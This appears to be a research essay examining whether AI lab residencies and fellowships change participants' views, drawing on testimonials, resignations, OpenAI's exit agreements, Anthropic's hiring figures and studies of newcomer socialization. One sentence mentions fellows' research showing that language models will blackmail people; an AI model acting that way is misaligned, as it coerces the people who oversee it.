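Julius Adebayo described one of the clearer changes of technical opinion in a December 2017 interview on Google's recruiting blog, while he was a resident. He had come to deep learning as a skeptic. To explain why, he cited a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, who supposedly said he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its tail with five. A model with enough parameters (adjustable numbers) can fit almost any data, so a good fit proves little, and neural networks have a great many parameters. Since arriving, Adebayo said, he had "come to appreciate working with neural networks".

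The reason he gave was that people around him were working on the models' problems with security, bias and stability. That doesn't really answer the objection about the elephant. He may have decided that the objection was weaker than he had thought, or only that neural networks were worth studying despite it. His own project assessed methods for explaining what neural networks do, which a skeptic might well choose to work on. Google was unlikely to feature a resident who had become more skeptical, since the interview ended with an invitation to apply for the residency.

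Ryan Dahl, a software engineer in the first Google Brain class, arrived hoping to turn grainy old films and television shows into sharp color ones. At the end of the year he still expected machine learning to transform nearly every industry, but he had become more cautious about developing models, which he had found very hard to build, train and debug. He attributed much of the difficulty to his inexperience. He had also seen some image-generating models stop working after small changes, and several of his side projects had failed, including an attempt to teach a neural network to factor large numbers.

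Dahl didn't record how hard he had expected the work to be, so it's unclear how much his view changed. His explanation for the change is fairly easy to believe because he described the experiments that went wrong. A year of debugging at a university would probably have taught him much the same thing.

Some of the changes are closer to habits than beliefs. During his doctorate, Raffel spent a lot of time getting the most out of a single GPU. At Brain he could easily run experiments on dozens or hundreds of them, and he found that people there cared less about fine-grained efficiency and more about scaling up. This let researchers be a bit more careless in setting up experiments, "for better or worse". A resident who learns to work this way might come to think of it as the normal way to do research, although Raffel seems too aware of the difference to have done so.

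Brydon Eastman, a mathematician who went through OpenAI's Residency, said that about half of his cohort got permanent jobs. He was speaking on a panel for OpenAI's online community, published as *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024). He said the people who didn't get jobs were typically less focused on execution, and that some, especially from academic backgrounds, had tried to perfect an idea mathematically before they had any good result. Many of these perfectionists would have left, so anyone who later polled the residents who stayed would find a group that believed in trying things quickly. Some of them would have learned this during the Residency, and others would have believed it before they arrived.

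### Two career plans that changed at Google

Before joining, Raffel had planned to do a postdoc. He still planned to do one after the residency, but by the end of the year he had decided to stay at Brain as a research scientist.

A postdoc had appealed to him because he wanted advice from a senior researcher and enjoyed mentoring others. Brain offered both, since he was joining a group led by Ian Goodfellow, an expert in the area he would work on, and could mentor residents and interns. He also valued the freedom to choose his research, the quality of his colleagues and the lab's openness about its results. As far as he could tell, nobody at Brain had to work on anything that would help a product, though he had the impression that doing so wouldn't hurt. He thought the only difference from a postdoc was that he wouldn't teach formal courses. His preferences therefore seem to have stayed much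 the same while he learned more about Brain. That learning was still an effect of the residency, because he could hardly have found out from outside how much freedom Brain's researchers had.

The other residents may have mattered too. Raffel thought he had realized how unusual Brain was while talking to a fellow resident, Sam, who had just written a paper on chemistry and wondered which other machine learning lab would have let him. A researcher hired alone could have had that conversation with a teammate, but residents have a particular reason to compare labs because they are all deciding what to do when their year ends.

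Raffel later moved to academia after all. His 2017 post can't explain that decision, since an account written at the end of a program records only what the person thought at the time. He attributed much of Brain's culture to its leaders, so he might have judged the lab differently under other leaders.

Melody Guan, another member of the first class, had intended to do her doctorate in statistics. In the testimonial that opens Metz and Liu's post, she said that the residency, her first exposure to both deep learning and serious programming, had spurred her to enroll in computer science at Stanford instead. Her statement has all four parts of a good report. Google's choice to publish it matters less than usual because other people could check that she enrolled at Stanford, whereas they couldn't check in the same way whether a resident had come to admire the company.

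### OpenAI's alumni, in testimonials and on a panel

OpenAI has published testimonials from at least five people who went through its programs. Kim, McLeavey and Ward appear in its announcement of the Residency, and Eloundou and Mossing appear on a later page for applicants.

| Participant | Program | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Kim | Scholar, 2021 | Not stated | Finds the scale and novelty of the engineering problems unique |
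| Christine McLeavey | Scholar and Fellow, 2018 | A year of studying AI through online courses | Confident enough to enter the field full-time |
| Jonathan Ward | Scholar and Fellow | Not stated | Has "a research taste" and reaches interesting questions faster |
| Tyna Eloundou | Resident | Not stated | Has learned to be "bold yet methodical" |
| Dan Mossing | Resident | Came from biology, with unspecified "doubts" | Has done the most fun research of his life |

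Three of the five participants do not say what they thought before the program. McLeavey was already heading towards AI, so the program seems to have made her more confident of getting there without changing her direction. Mossing's doubts could have been about his own ability, his chances of admission or AI itself. His statement describes a change of opinion about the field only if his doubts were about AI.

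Of the five remarks, Ward's comes closest to describing socialization. He credited his research taste, or sense of which questions are worth asking, to having a mentor, access to the company's tools and membership of its community. If he learned at OpenAI what makes a question interesting, he may also have taken on some of the company's priorities. Knowing which questions interested him before he arrived would help test this.

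OpenAI (2019) said that each Fellow in its second class went from "a machine learning beginner to core OpenAI contributor" in six months. This claim is about skill, and OpenAI made it while inviting applications for the next class.

Kim said much more about herself at the panel with Eastman. She had been a software engineer at startups. A few of her roommates were OpenAI researchers who had just published what she thought was GPT-2, an early language model, and they suggested that she look into large language models as the basis for a startup. Instead, she became interested in AGI and decided that it might be the coolest technology anyone could contribute to in their life. She studied on her own and then joined the Scholars program. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so she had probably been interested in AGI for a year or more when she became a Scholar.

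This is a good example of anticipatory socialization, and an unusual one because Kim identified the people who influenced her. OpenAI researchers had helped interest her in the subject at home, before she applied for anything. Her testimonial in the announcement includes none of this.

Eastman's interests seem to have been fairly stable. He had chosen mathematical biology partly because it was a young field with a lot left to discover, and he liked AI research for the same reason. After reading a blog post by Andrej Karpathy about neural networks that generate text, he followed OpenAI for some time before applying. He didn't mention the Residency changing his mind about anything important.

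### Opinions of the employer

Nadja Rhodes was one of eight people in OpenAI's first class of Scholars, in 2018, and her account is one of the few from participants that include complaints. In *Advice on OpenAI Scholars*, which she wrote as iconix (2018), she called the summer "definitely worthwhile" but warned applicants that the program was "quite unstructured" and could be mildly chaotic. She also thought OpenAI could do more to prepare Scholars for the job market.

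Her account suggests that the Scholars program was less like formal training than OpenAI's later description of it as "curriculum-based" implies. Each Scholar wrote their own syllabus and followed it for 13 weeks with a little guidance from a mentor. Nearly everyone planned too much and had to adjust. Scholars in Kim's 2021 class also worked on separate research projects. She found this more isolating than the Residency, though she was glad to have about eight others struggling with the same things. Scholars therefore entered as a group and learned largely apart from regular staff, but without a shared curriculum.

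Rhodes, a software engineer, also said that in the rush of the summer she stopped writing tests for her code, which "felt pretty bad as an engineer". She concluded that she should have spent more time on engineering fundamentals. Dahl, who came from software as well, complained at the end of his year that a culture of testing had not yet caught on in machine learning. Both still held their old field's view of testing after months in the new one, which is modest evidence that newcomers can learn a group's methods without accepting all its habits.

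The OpenAI panel was warmer about the company. Kim said it was the best place she had worked for collaboration. Eastman liked how objective its performance assessments felt, and said the Residency was like graduate school "if grad school was supportive". Both were employees speaking at a company event, and neither described an earlier opinion of OpenAI.

Eastman also explained that residents could be frank with their mentors because their managers, not their mentors, decided whether to offer them a job. Residents could ask a mentor questions that might make them look ignorant, and get an honest opinion of how close they were to being hired. Kim, who had recently mentored a resident, advised people to report failed experiments as well as successful ones.

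Both practices encourage candor about the work, but neither panelist discussed whether a resident could be equally candid about the company's strategy. A resident may well be safe admitting to her mentor that she doesn't understand a training method, but telling him that OpenAI should delay its next model would be riskier, since mentors and managers presumably talk to each other.

### Beliefs about AI risk

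None of the residents or Scholars above reported that a program had changed their beliefs about AI risk. This is unsurprising for the Google residents, who were writing in 2017 for readers mainly interested in what deep learning research was like. Adebayo told Google he was interested in guarantees that machine learning would be safe and reliable, but he presented this as a general interest, not as something he had learned on the Brain team.

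The residents Meta AI profiled in 2022 mostly talked about their projects, research skills and plans for a PhD. Jude Fernandes came closest to discussing a change in views, and felt "an urgency" to make sure that AI systems wouldn't cause harm. Fernandes described a clear change only in research skills, having struggled with open-ended questions before the residency and then received tools for handling them from mentors and collaborators.

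Ward went from OpenAI's earlier programs to its alignment team, so he may have thought a good deal about risk along the way. He doesn't explain in his testimonial how he came to choose alignment.

Anthropic's safety fellows ought to be the best source on this question, but two web searches and one news search for their posts, interviews and talks found no first-person account of how the fellowship had affected a fellow's views of AI risk or of Anthropic. These searches were too few to show that none exists, and a fellow could easily have discussed the subject on a podcast or a personal site. The fellows' research papers are easier to find, but a fellow can publish a paper showing that models will blackmail people without recording whether the result surprised her.

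Even a detailed account would need careful reading, because in its 2025 round Anthropic looked for people who were already worried about catastrophe and keen to join the company. A fellow who finished the program with those views probably held them when she started.

A change of mind about what to do would be more informative. For example, a fellow might arrive believing that companies should stop training larger models and leave believing that a careful company should train them before others do. Fellows who now work elsewhere would probably find it easier to write about this, and Anthropic says it has supported many who went on to work full-time on safety at other organizations.

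### Who writes, and when

People are more likely to write about a program that went well for them. Raffel published his account just after arranging to stay in a job he wanted. Eastman and Kim both worked at OpenAI when they spoke, and the half of Eastman's cohort who didn't get jobs were not on the panel. A former resident looking for work at another lab has little to gain from publicly explaining why OpenAI turned her down.

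Participants still waiting for a hiring decision have even more reason to be careful. Adebayo was still a resident when Google interviewed him, and if he hoped to stay, praising his colleagues could only have helped. He may have been sincere, but a privately disappointed resident would probably have said something similar.

Accounts given long afterwards are less reliable, because people tend to remember the events that led to their present job and forget the ones that didn't. Kim told the story of her roommates about five years after GPT-2 came out, when she had a successful career at OpenAI. Her account is still plausible, partly because it isn't especially flattering to the program, but it is weaker evidence than a diary from 2019 would be.

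The first Scholars blogged weekly from June 2018, and OpenAI invited the public to follow along. Those posts should be a better record of changing opinions than later recollections, because the Scholars wrote them without knowing how the summer would end. But the posts were part of the program, so the Scholars knew that OpenAI might be reading. The examples OpenAI listed were also on technical subjects, such as reinforcement learning. Rhodes published her list of cautions in October, after her last official post.

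Some of these biases don't favor the companies. News organizations are much more interested in a researcher who quits in alarm than in one whose opinion of her employer has fallen slightly. The public record therefore probably overrepresents people who were delighted or horrified, compared with those whose views changed slightly.

### Critics and how they joined

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research on pretraining, the first main stage of training a language model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he had been at Anthropic for four months. In an interview with TIME, which The Bhutanese reprinted, he said he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control, not because of any single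 breakthrough.

Coxon also compared what people believed at the two companies. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes him as writing that many at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought people at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He had heard colleagues there call the next year or two "crunch time". Evan Hubinger, a potential mentor for Anthropic's new residency, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade.

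Coxon therefore seems to have shared his colleagues' view of the danger but rejected their view of what to do about it. Fear of AI is a poor sign of dissent at Anthropic, because an employee can be very afraid and still agree with the company completely. Likewise, a fellow who leaves the program more frightened than she arrived may have moved closer to the company's outlook, though a reader who knew little about Anthropic might assume she had turned against it.

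It is unclear how much Coxon's views changed, because what he thought about AI risk before he joined OpenAI is unknown. He may have been worried from the start and only later decided that he couldn't take part. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He feared that the pressure to win would lead the company to cut corners later, so he objected to the race in general more than to anything he had seen Anthropic do.

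The press coverage doesn't establish how either company recruited him. He could have come through a residency, an ordinary application or a negotiated offer, so his case is not evidence about whether cohort programs produce critics.

Gretchen Krueger and Jacob Hilton, two former OpenAI employees, spoke out in 2024. The Decoder reported that Krueger wanted fundamental improvements in the company's decision-making, accountability and transparency, among other things, and worried that tech companies could disempower their critics by dividing them. Hilton wrote about the agreement he had signed on leaving. It isn't clear from the report how either of them had joined OpenAI.

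Sam McCandlish entered OpenAI through a cohort program. OpenAI lists him among the six Fellows in its first class, in summer 2018. He later left and co-founded Anthropic, which shows that participants don't always stay with the company. But leaving to start a rival isn't a public account of a changed opinion, and he could have formed his view of OpenAI long after the fellowship ended.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

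Until 2024, many people who left OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticize it. In May of that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper described the agreement OpenAI gave departing employees, in a passage that Willison quotes. It forbade them from ever criticizing the company, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

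Hilton had signed about a year earlier, "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". He was leaving on good terms and had no intention of criticizing the company, so the agreement may have suppressed very little in his case. Another employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and disclosed the terms to Vox. In a redacted copy of an OpenAI off-boarding agreement, the employee also promises not to bring the legal claims it releases, except for some that employees can't waive.

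OpenAI changed its policy after the disclosures. In a memo that CNBC saw, the company told former employees that it had not canceled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. NBC Los Angeles reported that OpenAI would also remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure paperwork. The company promised to release former employees from existing clauses unless it had also agreed not to criticize them. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI was "incredibly sorry" that it had not changed the language sooner.

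Outsiders still could not easily tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post, noted that few people had publicly confirmed their release from the non-disparagement agreement. Because the agreement also barred signers from disclosing that it existed, someone who kept quiet might still be bound by it or might have nothing to add. The post invited former employees who were free to speak to confirm this for a public spreadsheet.

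The effect on alumni of cohort programs would have depended on how much equity they had. A Scholar who received a stipend for 13 weeks presumably had none to lose, while a former resident who was hired, worked at OpenAI for another year and then left might have had a great deal. The former resident would know far more about how the Residency and the job had affected her views, but before 2024 she would also have had far more reason to withhold criticism, though not praise. The shortage of public criticism from OpenAI's alumni in those years is therefore weak evidence that they were satisfied.

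## What the published hiring and publication figures show

The company that runs a program can count all its participants, including those who never write about it. Anthropic has published several sets of figures for its Fellows Program since late 2025, and OpenAI once gave a count of hires from its early programs. These figures cover how many participants produced papers and how many the company hired, but not what participants believed before or after the program.

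### Anthropic's percentages

The earliest hiring and publication rates seem to come from Anthropic's December 2025 post on X. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025), the company had hired 40% of its first cohort full-time, and 80% of the cohort had published their research as papers. The article gives both 2025 and 2026 as the date of the program's planned expansion, so its exact wording may not be Anthropic's. The company has since changed both the numbers and how it describes them.

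| Statement | Papers | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| X post, December 2025 | 80% of the first cohort published papers | 40% of the first cohort hired full-time |
| Listing with a January 12, 2026 deadline | Over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts produced papers | Over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
| Safety listing with an April 26, 2026 deadline | Over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers | 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer |
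| Program page, autumn 2026 | Over 65% of fellows published work; more than 200 had taken part | Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time to work on AI safety |

In the January listing, Anthropic attributed the 80% figure to its "previous cohorts", but by April it attributed the figure to only one of them. The figure probably always described the pilot, since the second cohort had started only in October.

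The pilot was also small, with 10 to 15 fellows planned, so one person's decision would move the rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. If five of 12 fellows joined, for example, the program's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The drop from over 40% to over 35% is therefore not evidence that Anthropic became more selective or that fellows became less interested in working there.

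The 35% figure is more reliable because it covers many more people. Anthropic doesn't say how many fellows had finished by then, but if the number were 150, for example, at least 53 would have joined. The 25–50% range in the April listing suggests that the rate varied quite a lot between cohorts, but Anthropic doesn't say which cohort had the lowest rate and which had the highest.

### Offers and hires

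The January listing's 40% is the share of fellows who received offers, while the current page's 35% is the share who joined. The two figures don't cover the same group of fellows, so the difference between them doesn't show that 5% declined an offer.

For the first cohort, the figure in the X post apparently refers to hires and the one in the listing to offers, and both are about 40%. Perhaps everyone who got an offer accepted it, one person declined and rounding hid the difference, or whoever wrote the listing used the two words interchangeably.

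An offer mainly reflects the company's opinion of the fellow, while a hire also depends on pay, family, other available jobs and the fellow's opinion of the company. A fellow who declined an offer because she had lost confidence in Anthropic's approach would be one of the most informative people to ask about the program, but the published figures don't identify such fellows.

The current wording is also narrower in that it counts only fellows who joined Anthropic "to work full-time on AI safety". Read literally, that leaves out a fellow who joined a team that makes Claude better at writing code, so the share of fellows who joined the company may be higher than 35%.

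### What counts as a paper

The fall in the publication rate, from over 80% to over 65%, looks larger but may mean just as little. The newer figure is for fellows in general, not for "past cohorts", so it may include fellows still doing their research. The cohort that began in July 2026 isn't due to finish until November. If 50 of 200 fellows were still working and had published nothing, and 130 of the other 150 had published, the rate would be 65% for the whole group and 87% for those who had finished.

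Anthropic also switched from counting papers to counting published "work", which could include more than papers. One of its examples is a method for tracing the steps inside a language model, which the fellows released for other researchers to use. A broader definition should raise the rate, so this change can't explain the fall.

The rate also counts fellows, not papers. The January listing names two fellows for each of its three example projects, so ten published fellows could have produced only five papers. Anthropic gives "a paper submission" as an example of a public output, so a fellow may count as successful before the paper is accepted.

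It is harder to tell how much of this output the program caused. The LessWrong post *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates, from anecdotal evidence, that the median person admitted to a full-time, paid safety fellowship already has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference, or an equivalent achievement. Anthropic tells applicants they don't need published papers. But if most successful applicants have them, many fellows would probably have published something in the same months without the program, though perhaps on another subject. A fair test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but Anthropic has published nothing about those applicants.

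### OpenAI's one in six

When OpenAI announced its Residency, it said it had hired more than 20 full-time employees through its mentorship programs over three years, making up one in six of its technical staff. That implies a technical staff of somewhat more than 120.

OpenAI's figure is the share of its staff hired from its programs, so it isn't comparable to Anthropic's 35%, which is the share of fellows Anthropic hired. OpenAI didn't give the total number of Scholars and Fellows, so its conversion rate is unknown. Its 20 hires would be a rate of 50% if 40 people had gone through the programs, or 25% if 80 had.

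It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted hires who had already left, such as Sam McCandlish, who had gone to co-found Anthropic. If it did, the hires who remained made up less than one in six of the staff. But a headcount can understate influence. Christine McLeavey, a Scholar and Fellow in 2018, was managing OpenAI's Multimodal team by the time of the announcement.

The share has almost certainly fallen since. OpenAI expected to take a little over 30 residents in 2024. If it had hired 30 residents a year for three years and kept them all, they would have made up about 3% of its more than 3,000 staff by July 2025. Their share of the technical staff would be higher, but probably still well below one in six.

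A small program can still supply much of a small team. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to lead the Fellows Program, Anthropic credited it and similar programs with "a majority of our research papers and new hires" on the Alignment Science team in recent months. The hiring claim covers only new hires, not the whole team, and "similar programs" could include ones that Anthropic doesn't run. But if the claim is roughly right, the people who choose fellows and decide which of them get offers are also choosing much of the future team. A modest preference for agreeable fellows would then greatly affect the views found on the team, even if it didn't change any fellow's beliefs.

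The best available figure for OpenAI's Residency is Eastman's estimate that about half of his cohort stayed. Hehir says a very high share stayed, but she may be describing other cohorts or may consider half very high. A residency should retain a larger share of its participants than a safety fellowship because residents are already employees.

There is no published retention rate for Google's residency. Antognini says "most" of the second cohort were expected to stay, and the alumni say "many" of the first were staying. Even if most residents were expected to stay, several could have left by choice for a doctorate, and others because Google didn't want them.

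### Where the 1.6% admission rate comes from

A LessWrong roadmap from May 2026 reports that Anthropic's Fellows Program had 32 participants from more than 2,000 applications in its autumn 2025 cohort, an acceptance rate of "at most 1.6%". It links to an X post from the account PingbangHu, which is not an Anthropic account, for these numbers. A rate of about 1.6% is often given for the program in general, including in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), which credits the roadmap.

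Virginia Tech's *ECE Ph.D. student awarded prestigious Anthropic Fellowship* (2025) reported the same numbers at the time, describing Bilgehan Sel, a doctoral student there, as one of 32 people accepted from 2,000 applicants worldwide. The university presumably got the numbers from Sel, who may have got them from the same source as the X post, so the two reports might not be independent.

The figure of 32 fellows fits Anthropic's announced plan to select approximately that many, which Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025) reported in July. The number of applications has no similar support, so the 1.6% acceptance rate is plausible for the second cohort but unconfirmed by Anthropic. There is no good reason to apply it to the larger cohorts of 2026.

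For comparison, the roadmap lists an acceptance rate of about 5% for the summer 2026 round of MATS, the independent mentoring program. For the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a part-time online program, it lists a rate of about 20% for people who applied to three to five projects. These rates depend partly on how many people apply, so a program's acceptance rate can fall just because the program becomes better known.

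At an admission rate this low, Anthropic could have filled the whole cohort with people who fully shared its view of AI risk, whether or not it meant to. If only 5% of 2,000 applicants held that view, there would still be 100 of them for 32 places. The admission rate doesn't show whether this happened, and most of that round's selection process tested programming and research skills.

### An invented example

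Hiring alone can produce agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 fellows start a program, and 50 favor the company's strategy on AI safety while 50 doubt it. By the end, 25 of those in favor and ten of the doubters have moved into permanent jobs, and nobody has changed their mind.

| | In favor | Doubtful | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 fellows | 50 | 50 | 50% |
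| The 35 who joined | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| The 65 who didn't join | 25 | 40 | 38% |

The company's published figure would be a conversion rate of 35%, which is correct but doesn't show whether the program changed fellows' views of the strategy. A survey of the 35 new employees would find that 71% favor it, and someone who knew that the fellows started out evenly divided might well conclude that the program had persuaded people.

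The same result could come from people changing their minds. Suppose instead that views don't affect who gets hired, and the 35 who join include 17 who favored the strategy at the start and 18 who had doubts. If eight of the doubters come to favor it, 25 of the 35 are in favor, which is again 71%.

Surveying every fellow at the start and end would distinguish the two cases. In the first, 50 out of 100 would be in favor both times. In the second, the number would rise to 58, assuming only fellows who joined had changed their minds. The survey would have to link each person's two answers, because totals can hide changes that cancel out. If ten doubters were persuaded and ten supporters became doubtful, the total would still be 50, although a fifth of the fellows had changed their minds.

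Surveying only the people who joined would also distinguish these two cases, and it would be much easier for a company to do. But it would miss anyone the program had put off. Ten of the hundred fellows might arrive in favor of the strategy, come to doubt it because of what they saw, and leave without joining, and the survey would not record their change of view.

A few fellows have incidentally left a record of the views they held when they started. In his interview with Virginia Tech, published the month his cohort began, Sel called Anthropic one of the leading organizations building AI "designed to be safe and aligned from the ground up". He was already researching safe decision-making in language models. If he praises the company in similar terms afterwards, that will be no reason to think the fellowship changed his mind.

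Figures on offers would help show who did the selecting. In the first version of the example, the company might have made offers to 25 supporters and ten doubters, all of whom accepted, in which case it favored people who agreed with it, deliberately or not. Or it might have made 25 offers to each group, and 15 doubters declined. The conversion rate is 35% either way, but the offer rate is 35% in the first case and 50% in the second. Anthropic could publish both rates for the same cohort without revealing anything about an individual, at least now that its cohorts are larger than the pilot.

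Later departures would again change the share who favor the strategy. If five of the ten doubters who joined resigned within a year and everyone else stayed, 25 of the remaining 30, or 83%, would favor it. A statement that 35% of fellows "subsequently joined" would still be true.

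## What studies of newcomers at other employers show

Researchers have followed newcomers into accounting firms, call centers and many other workplaces, and a few measured newcomers' values before the employer could influence them and again afterward. None of the studies discussed here followed newcomers at an AI company. Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, combined the results of 183 studies. About 12% of the studies they reviewed covered engineers, IT staff and other high-tech workers, and 4% covered interns, but their breakdown has no category for AI companies.

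The studies of technology workers mostly measured how well newcomers settled in. Among IT workers, for example, newcomers who sought more feedback were better accepted by their colleagues. But newcomers can be accepted by their colleagues without sharing any of their opinions.

### Hiring for values and changing them

Chatman (1991), in *Matching People and Organizations*, tracked the early careers of 171 entry-level auditors at eight of the largest public accounting firms in the United States and compared each recruit's values with the firm's. Recruits whose values already matched the firm's adjusted more quickly and were more satisfied with their jobs. Those who received the most vigorous socialization also fitted the firm's values better than those who received less. Selection and socialization therefore both seem to have been at work in these firms.

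The second result is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned auditors to receive more or less socialization. Someone who liked the firm might have gone to more of its events, and senior staff might have spent more time with recruits who already seemed to belong. Sharing a firm's values also doesn't mean agreeing with its plans, since two people who care equally about honesty and careful work can disagree completely about whether to train a larger model.

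Other research supports the idea that employers select people who already fit. Cable and Judge (1997), in *Interviewers' Perceptions of Person-Organization Fit and Organizational Selection Decisions*, studied 38 interviewers and 93 applicants. The interviewers could judge with some accuracy how well an applicant's values matched the organization's, and they used that judgment to assess fit. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, found that elite professional service firms wanted competent people who also resembled their own staff in tastes, leisure pursuits and manner. An AI lab could therefore select for outlook without meaning to, even in an interview meant to be about research.

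Cable and Parsons's 2001 study is unusually well suited to the question of who changes. They surveyed people three times over two years, from before the participants looked for jobs until 18 months after they left college. Starting that early let them capture some anticipatory socialization.

Changes in newcomers' values and their own sense of fitting in were both associated with sequential and fixed entry, and with serial entry and investiture. Collective and formal entry had no relationship with fit in this study, which counts against the view that a cohort changes people mainly by putting them through the same experience together. If the result held at Google, residents' mentors and the known stages of orientation would have mattered more than a month of shared classes. But this was one study, and the employers had chosen their own tactics, so firms that planned people's first year carefully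 may have differed in other ways too.

Kim, Cable and Kim (2005), in *Socialization tactics, employee proactivity, and person-organization fit*, found a link between institutionalized tactics and perceived fit among 279 pairs of employees and supervisors at seven South Korean organizations. The strength of the link depended on what newcomers did on their own initiative, so the same program can affect active and passive participants differently.

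Newcomers' perceived fit can rise without any change in their views. A fellow may feel that she belongs after four months among friendly colleagues, or she may find that the company was closer to her views than she had expected. Cooper Thomas, Van Vianen and Anderson (2004) measured perceived fit separately from the actual match in values, both at entry and four months later. A study of whether AI fellows change their views would need to do the same.

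### Who changes the job

Jones reported in 1986 that, as he had predicted, newcomers onboarded with institutionalized tactics tended to accept their roles as given, while those onboarded with individualized tactics tended to change them. The link between institutionalized tactics and accepting the role was stronger among newcomers with less confidence in their own abilities.

Ten years later, Ashforth and Saks surveyed business school graduates for *Socialization tactics*, four months and again ten months into their new jobs. Graduates who described a more institutionalized entry reported less role innovation, both attempted and actual. For example, a resident who proposes that outside reviewers should approve every model release, and whose manager says no, has attempted role innovation but hasn't achieved it.

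The same graduates reported less stress, less confusion about their roles and less intention to quit. An employer that gives newcomers a comfortable, well-organized start may therefore get fewer new ideas from them. A newcomer who wants to change a lab might do better with a less organized start, if she can tolerate it long enough to accomplish something.

These results are more relevant to the question about AI labs than findings on job satisfaction are, and they favor Jones's general prediction. But Ashforth and Saks relied on graduates' own reports of both how they were brought into the job and how they behaved in it. The type of job could also explain part of the relationship. A bank that trains hundreds of people for the same position will probably plan their entry and leave them little room to redesign the work, while a small startup may have neither a training program nor an established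 job to preserve.

### Which dimensions matter most

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies to estimate an average relationship, appeared in 2007. One, by Bauer and colleagues, covered 70 studies. The other, *Socialization tactics and newcomer adjustment* by Saks, Uggerslev and Fassina, focused on tactics and covered 30 articles. Both found that newcomers adjusted better under institutionalized tactics. QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a research summary for child welfare agencies, describes the links between these tactics and fit, satisfaction, commitment and intention to quit as moderate, and the links with performance and actual turnover as modest.

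In their 2025 meta-analysis, Bauer and colleagues grouped the six dimensions into three pairs and related them to four signs of adjustment: acceptance by colleagues, clarity about the role, mastery of its tasks and perceived fit. The table gives the range of average correlations for each pair. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Bauer and colleagues count anything above 0.26 as large.

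| Pair of tactics | Weakest correlation | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Serial and investiture | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Sequential and fixed | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Collective and formal | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The order is broadly the same as in the study by Cable and Parsons, with having a guide and being accepted mattering most, and starting in a group and learning apart from regular staff mattering least. How the guides behave also matters. Mentoring and support from existing staff correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the four signs of adjustment. Being undermined by them correlated at −0.39 to −0.50 with the three signs that had been studied, though the studies were few. Antognini's complaint about uneven mentoring at Google therefore concerned one of the more important parts of the program.

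These correlations are not evidence of conformity, because none of the four outcomes is role orientation and only perceived fit has much to do with values. A newcomer can understand her job perfectly, for example, and still disagree with how the company has designed it.

Jones expected fixed timetables and investiture (a warm welcome) to make newcomers more custodial, whereas Van Maanen and Schein expected both tactics to leave them freer. The evidence here leans slightly towards Jones. Cable and Parsons found changes in newcomers' values alongside two pairs of tactics, one combining a fixed timetable with a known sequence of stages and the other combining investiture with a role model. But both sides expect a known sequence and a role model to make newcomers more custodial, so these could account for all of the value changes.

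Studies that average all six dimensions can't settle the disagreement either. Most of them use Jones's questionnaire or one derived from it, and Jones put investiture at the institutionalized end of the scale. Even if a higher average goes with less innovation, investiture itself could be linked to more innovation and be outweighed by the other five tactics. A fair test would report a separate result for each tactic.

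The questionnaire causes a second problem for comparisons with individually negotiated hires. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013) write in *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?* that researchers who followed Jones have treated individualized socialization as the absence of any program, with no training, timetable or mentor. One item measures whether newcomers learned much of their job informally, by trial and error. That describes a neglected junior employee much better than Yi Tay, whose future colleagues courted him for over a year. The finding that individualized entry is associated with innovation may therefore not apply to senior researchers whom a lab recruits one at a time and supports well.

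### An experiment at a call center

Cable and colleagues varied the onboarding itself instead of asking newcomers to describe it. They worked with Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company whose agents answered customers' questions about things like airline tickets and printers. New agents started and trained together in batches of 15 to 25, whichever version of the onboarding they received.

The researchers added an hour to the first day of orientation for some batches. In one version, 96 agents heard a senior manager talk about expressing themselves at Wipro, worked alone on a problem about surviving at sea, and wrote about what they were like at their best. They then used what they had written to introduce themselves to their group, and got sweatshirts and badges with their own names on them. In another version, 101 agents heard a manager and a star employee praise the company, wrote about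 what made them proud to join it, and got sweatshirts and badges with Wipro's name on them. A control group of 408 had the usual orientation.

After about seven months, turnover was 27% higher in the group that had focused on the company, and 47% higher in the control group, than in the group that had focused on individuals. The differences look much larger in the study's main statistical model, which adjusted for age, experience, gender, location and customer account. In that model, the odds of leaving were 250% higher in the company group and 157% higher in the control group than in the individual group. Odds exaggerate differences in rates when many people leave, but that alone can't explain the larger figures, so the size of the effect depends quite heavily on the adjustments. The company and control groups also switch order in the model, although the difference between them wasn't statistically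 significant.

Customer satisfaction data were available for only one account. Agents in the individual group did better than the control group, but not significantly better than the company group.

Random assignment would make these comparisons much more convincing than a survey. It should spread confident people and people who already love the company roughly evenly across the groups, so a later difference would probably be due to the onboarding. Cable and colleagues assigned whole batches and didn't describe a random draw. The 96 agents in the individual group would have filled only about four to six batches, so one especially good trainer could have affected the result. Still, the agents didn't choose their version of the onboarding, which removes one of the main problems with the survey studies.

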